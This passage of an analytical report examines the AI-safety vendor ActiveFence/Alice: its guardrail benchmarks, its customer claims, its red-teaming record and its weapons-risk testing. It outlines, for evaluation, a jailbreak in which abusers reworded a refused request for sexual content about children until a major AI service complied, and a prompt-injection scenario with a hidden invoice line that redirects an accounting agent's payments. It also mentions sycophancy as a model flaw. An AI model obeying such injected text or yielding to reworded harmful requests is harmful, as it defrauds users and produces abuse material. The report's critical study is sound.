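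Researchers outside the company have found that many guardrails do much worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, 145 of them newly written. The model with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91% of the existing prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones.

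That comparison overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. About 500 of the 1,300 existing prompts were harmless, while almost all the new ones were attacks, so a model that rarely flags anything would do worse on the new set for that reason alone. One of Meta's models, LlamaGuard-3-8B, fell from 51% to 25%, but it caught only 22% of attacks across the whole test, so its fall is weak evidence about new attacks. Qwen3Guard's fall is stronger evidence, because it caught 82% of attacks overall. Young also warns that the new set was small and that its author may have favoured attacks expected to succeed.

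Unfamiliar inputs can also cause false alarms. At IBM Research, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They trained some of the detectors themselves, so they knew which datasets were new to each one. On unfamiliar datasets, the recall of their best detector fell from 0.96 to 0.91 and its precision from 0.98 to 0.53. Attacks were rarer in the unfamiliar data, but that alone would have lowered precision only to about 0.89. The rest of the fall came from a higher false-positive rate, which rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, by calculation from the published scores.

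The IBM study also tested ProtectAI's detector, one of ActiveFence's five competitors. On the study's main test set, the detector caught 22% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.6% of harmless prompts. ActiveFence had reported 72% and 27.5% on its own benchmark, for which it chose the prompts. The two teams may have used different versions of the detector, but a gap this wide shows how much a detector's score depends on the test prompts.

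Neither Young nor Zizzo and colleagues tested an ActiveFence or Alice product. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, but Zizzo and colleagues included Microsoft's and OpenAI's. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, lists Microsoft's and Lakera's but not Alice's. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) covers three of the competitors from ActiveFence's benchmark, but not ActiveFence's own detector. It draws on 18 datasets and tests classifiers on whole datasets left out of their training, which would be a good way to check ActiveFence's lead.

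WonderFence would be harder to test than most guardrails because its main selling point is a detector trained for one customer's policy. A public test could use a made-up policy and give every vendor the same examples. For now, buyers have to do their own testing. Alice offers to measure the false-positive rate on a customer's own data. A company could also run WonderFence in detect-only mode for a few weeks and have staff check a sample of messages, including some the filter did not flag.

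## What supports its marketing claims about customers and experience?

### Who was named, and when

In a January 2024 forecast of the year's main risks from generative AI, ActiveFence (2024) wrote that it worked with "seven leading foundation model organizations and Generative AI applications". By spring 2025, its home page showed the logos of Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA, mixed with those of Riot Games, Niantic, Deliveroo and the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people. A visitor could not tell from the logos who had bought AI testing and who had bought content moderation.

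In January 2026 Alice added Black Forest Labs to the list and said it protected "7 of the world's 10 largest AI foundation models". That June, Globes called the company Anthropic's protective wall in a Hebrew headline. In August, Alice (2026) itself named Anthropic and Google, alongside Cohere, as labs whose models it tests before release, and said it worked with eight of the ten leading AI labs.

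These counts measure different things. The 2024 figure included applications, so a game studio with an AI character could have been one of the seven. The January 2026 figure counted models, and one developer can own several of the ten largest. The August figure counted labs. The rise from seven to eight may therefore not represent a new customer. Alice did not list the ten labs in its announcement or explain how it ranked them.

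"Works with" is also vague. Meta develops AI models, but in August Alice listed it as a platform whose users Alice protects. If any business relationship counts, Meta could be one of the eight labs even if Alice has never tested its models. Alice's announcements and website connect its AI work with six large companies: Amazon, Cohere, NVIDIA, Black Forest Labs, Anthropic and Google. Even if all six are in the top ten, at least two of the eight labs are missing from that list.

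The evidence for the six varies a good deal:

| Company | Named by | Evidence | Relationship it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Spring 2025 | Amazon's own account of tests on its Nova models | Customer for AI testing |
| Cohere | Spring 2025 | Testimonial from its head of AI safety, on ActiveFence's website | Customer for AI testing and data |
| Black Forest Labs | January 2026 | The company's case study | Customer for AI testing, by Alice's account |
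| NVIDIA | Spring 2025 | Logo, and both companies' pages about their technology | Technology partner |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Newspaper headline, then Alice's announcement | Customer for AI testing, by Alice's account |
| Google | August 2026 | Alice's announcement | Customer for AI testing and platform safety, by Alice's account |

Amazon's account is the strongest of these, but ActiveFence claimed more about the results than Amazon did. ActiveFence's undated *Case Studies* page says that its tests of Nova Premier, then Amazon's most advanced model, "positioned Nova as safer than its competitors". The page's summary names no competitors and gives no scores. As Amazon's supplier, ActiveFence has an obvious reason to publish a flattering comparison, so this claim deserves less trust than Amazon's count of prompts.

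Alice's claims about Anthropic and Google are probably true in some form, because both companies could easily have denied a false claim in a widely reported funding announcement. It is harder to establish what they bought. Dina reports that Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality. Alice also has a visible connection to Google on the platform side, as it advertises a recorded conversation with Google's Nidhi Lahoti about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law on non-consensual intimate images. The conversation covers deepfakes, but it is not evidence that Alice tests Google's models.

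### Customers, partners and platforms

NVIDIA's place on the customer lists is the most doubtful. Both companies' pages describe a technology partnership, though NVIDIA may also have bought something from the company. NVIDIA names ActiveFence among the security companies in an article about its "safety recipe", a set of tools and methods for protecting AI agents. Alice's *NVIDIA guardrails are built for everyone. WonderSuite is built for you* labels the relationship "Partner + Integration". WonderFence plugs into NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for controlling what an AI application does. Alice therefore supplies companies that use NVIDIA's tools, which is different from testing NVIDIA's models for NVIDIA.

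The October 2026 work on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models was also a partnership. Sugue (2026), in *Alice helps train NVIDIA Nemotron models for safety*, describes two projects, one with Inflection AI, which makes the personal assistant Pi, and one with AI21.

Inflection AI wanted to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and unhealthy attachment to the assistant. Alice created more than 20 personas for multi-turn conversations. Some were vulnerable people with no bad intentions, while others were trying to manipulate the model. The companies say training on the resulting data raised Pi's "alignment score" by 30%, with unnecessary refusals at 1.6%. Sugue does not say what the score measures or where it started, so the 30% increase could be a rise from 10 to 13 or from 50 to 65.

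The 41-point gain in resistance came from ActiveFence's work with AI21 on prompt injections hidden in emails and documents. The companies described the trained model's performance as competitive with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

The chief executives of Inflection AI and AI21 and a senior director at NVIDIA all praised the work on the record. AI21's Ori Goshen said his company had trained the model on attacks that Alice had seen "in the wild". These remarks are good confirmation that the projects took place and that AI21 used Alice's data. But none of the three said in those remarks that their company had paid Alice, and all had their own products to promote. The remarks are not enough to count Inflection AI and AI21 as customers.

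Alice's claim to protect more than three billion people, whether or not it is accurate, describes its older business and is weak evidence of how many people use an AI model that Alice has tested. ActiveFence was already claiming "over three billion users daily" in May 2023, the month it announced its first AI services, and the number has barely changed since, despite the growth of the AI business. It is probably an estimate of how many people use the platforms that buy from Alice. In August 2026, Globes likewise listed Google, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Meta, TikTok and Amazon together as customers, and its summary didn't separate the older work from the AI work.

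### Confidentiality and the embedded evaluators

Secrecy is normal in commercial security testing. A developer would not want a contractor to announce that an unreleased model can write persuasive extremist propaganda in Urdu, and doing so could help extremists. However, because of secrecy about the models, outsiders cannot connect Alice's customer list to any change in a particular model.

Anthropic and OpenAI made different arrangements with some outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report.

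METR has already used these rights in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which important evidence it could not discuss.

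OpenAI started an embedded assessment pilot with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states in advance what Transluce plans to assess and expects to publish.

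These arrangements have critics. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Alice. METR and Apollo work partly to inform the public, while developers hire Alice to help fix their products. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard ordinary contractors aren't expected to meet. The outside testers OpenAI routinely uses would be a closer comparison, and OpenAI has also published information about their confidentiality and publication terms.

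Still, METR and Apollo show that a tester can keep sensitive findings private while disclosing the terms of its work. Without helping attackers, Alice could say how long a typical engagement with a leading lab lasts, whether it tests a model before or after the developer adds safeguards, and whether the customer can block publication. Amazon published the number and categories of ActiveFence's prompts for Nova, so at least one large customer did not consider such details secret.

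### The company's case for its experience

Alice argues that the people who abuse AI models are often the same people who abused social networks, and that it has watched them for years. Bar writes that the company learned from "every loophole exploited by people who wanted to cause harm" while working with large platforms. It also had analysts who could read many languages and recognise coded terms.

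Bar's second argument, that AI models learned from the same malicious material the company had been tracking, is weaker. Harmful text in the training data helps explain why a model can produce such text, but testers still have to try requests to find out which ones get past the model's safety training.

According to SiliconANGLE, Alice's analysts spent most of the company's history tracking fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation, and everything they logged went into a collection called Rabbit Hole. Alice says the collection contains billions of "adversarial data points" on subjects from child exploitation and fraud to prompt injection. Eric Levine of Apax Digital, one of Alice's investors, describes a loop in which Alice draws its tests from real attacks, uses the tests to improve its guardrails, and uses the behaviour of live systems to improve both.

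The loop is plausible, and it would give Alice an advantage over a firm that tests only with attacks from published papers. The claims about the collection's size are harder to believe. Alice calls it the world's largest dataset of adversarial and harmful content, but doesn't define a data point, which might be a whole conversation or a single username. Meta and Google remove huge numbers of harmful posts and presumably have very large collections too. Alice also said in its January press release that "over a decade" of continuous monitoring supports Rabbit Hole, but the company was eight years old at most, and it cited "8 years of data" in the same release.

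The relevance of the data matters more than its size. A million scam adverts would do little to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but fifty conversations in which abusers explain how they fooled an image generator could be very useful.

### The May 2023 report

ActiveFence first advertised this knowledge to AI developers in *Generative AI: The New Attack Vector for Platforms*, the report it released with its six AI services. The company said it had "far-reaching access" to communities of abusers on the open and dark web, including those devoted to child abuse, terrorism and fraud.

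The report's best-known figure was a 172% increase in the volume of shared child sexual abuse material made with generative AI in the first quarter of 2023. The press release doesn't name the comparison period or give a starting number, so the increase could have been from 25 items to 68 or from 25,000 to 68,000. Capable image generators had become widely available only in 2022, so the starting number may have been small. ActiveFence may also have found more because it had begun looking harder.

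Its second figure came from a poll that the administrators of a closed forum ran among almost 3,000 child predators. ActiveFence reported that 78% "have or plan to use" generative AI for abuse material and that the remaining 22% had plans to try it. People who were planning to use it could belong to either group. Taken literally, the figures mean that every respondent had used generative AI for this purpose or planned to.

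The most likely explanation is a wording mistake. Perhaps 78% had already used the technology and 22% intended to. The poll may also have offered no way to answer no, or only interested members may have responded. In any of these cases, the poll cannot show how common AI use was among offenders in general.

The poll does support ActiveFence's claim of access, though, because an analyst could see it only by getting into the forum or obtaining material from someone who had. For a developer deciding whether to hire ActiveFence, that access mattered more than the percentages. The report also described tactics that a tester can turn directly into tests. Abusers switched languages, replaced forbidden words with suggestive ones, and shared phrases that worked. In one example, a major AI service refused to write a sexual story about children, then wrote one after the user changed a few words.

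Other examples were closer to ordinary platform monitoring. ActiveFence had found a fake image of Vladimir Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping, which reached 10 million users, and a fake audio recording in which a British reporter appeared to call for rebellion. These finds show skill at detecting what people have made with AI, but not at making a model refuse to produce it.

ActiveFence continued to publish growth rates without starting numbers. In its January 2024 forecast, it said that dark-web discussion of making AI-generated intimate images of women without their consent had risen by 360%, and that producers of AI-made child abuse material had "emerged and increased by 335%". If the producers emerged during the period, the starting number must have been close to zero, so even a small increase would produce a large percentage.

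### Where the experience should carry over

The argument that moderation experience carries over to generative AI is strongest for hate speech, extremism and child safety, where the harm is usually in the content itself, whether a person or a model produces it. An analyst who knows that a harmless-looking number or emoji is an extremist code can test whether a model recognises it, and can spot it in the model's answers. Analysts who have spent years applying platforms' rules also have practice with borderline cases, such as a historian quoting propaganda.

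Cohere and Amazon both seem to have bought the service for this reason, and Amazon hired other specialists for weapons.

The 2024 forecast shows ActiveFence applying older knowledge to a new technology. The company warned that two harmless inputs could combine to produce something harmful, such as ordinary adult language spoken in a childlike voice. A filter that checked the words and the sound separately might pass both. Recognizing the danger requires understanding child abuse and knowing that the model can combine the two inputs.

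Yet the same forecast shows that customers wanted help outside the company's original field. In late 2023, many of its AI customers had requested more work on copyright. Customers and prospective customers were also worried about bad financial, legal and medical advice. A chatbot can invent a tax rule without any abuser being involved, and years in extremist forums don't prepare the company to catch that error. The company's experience is partly relevant to its work on sycophancy with Inflection AI. It has dealt with vulnerable users through customers such as the Trevor Project, but an assistant that agrees too readily is a different problem from a stranger who preys on someone.

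### Agents and weapons

ActiveFence pointed out in its early post on generative AI that users can manipulate an AI tool more easily than a social network. The difference has grown now that AI agents can send emails, change records and spend money.

Suppose an attacker hides a line in an invoice telling an AI accounting agent to send future payments to a new bank account. The line contains no slur, threat or obscenity, and an honest supplier might write the same thing. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the agent is allowed to do. Experience with fraud may help a tester write a convincing invoice. To find the agent's weakness, the tester also needs to know how the agent separates instructions from data and which of its tools can cause damage.

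Alice has evidently acquired some of this skill. In the workplace benchmark by Cohen and Simon Segal, its attacks beat every leading model in most scenarios in the first round. The benchmark does not establish that the skill came from monitoring social networks, since a security company without that history might have written equally good attacks.

The AI21 project has the same limitation. A model trained to resist prompt injection should improve with almost any decent set of examples. To measure what Rabbit Hole contributes, Alice could train two copies of a model, one on its own attacks and one on the same number of publicly available attacks, then test both on attacks written by a third party. A clearly better result from the first copy would strongly support the company's claim about its experience.

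Alice now says it has more than 150 researchers in what it calls one of the world's largest AI security research labs. Amazon earlier said ActiveFence's team had "more than 150" specialists during the Nova work. The match may be a coincidence, but some of the AI security researchers may be the company's existing abuse specialists under a new description. A breakdown of the researchers' backgrounds would help customers judge how much technical expertise they are buying.

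Someone who monitors extremist forums may know who wants to build a weapon and how they would ask a chatbot for help. That knowledge helps in writing test questions, but judging the chatbot's answers takes scientific training.

In its 2025 weapons-risk test, ActiveFence compared two widely used language models, which it did not name. Testers sent single prompts asking the models to create harmful content, retrieve dangerous information or describe how to carry out a harmful act. Writing as non-experts, they got unsafe answers more than 25% of the time, and the rate was higher when they posed as experts or malicious users. Unsafe answers were most common on nuclear and biological subjects.

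Publishing only aggregate results was sensible, since the prompts and answers could have been dangerous. But ActiveFence could safely have published the number of prompts. If a 25% rate came from 40 answers, the margin of error would put the true rate between roughly 12% and 38%, compared with about 24% to 26% for 4,000 answers. ActiveFence also did not explain who judged the answers or whether they had scientific training.

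The higher rate for experts is especially hard to interpret. An expert may have obtained information that would really help someone build a weapon, or may have asked technical questions and received textbook answers that looked alarming to a reviewer. ActiveFence concluded that even basic prompts could produce harmful results and recommended its own red-teaming and guardrails. Its figures support the narrower conclusion that the two models often gave answers ActiveFence considered unsafe.
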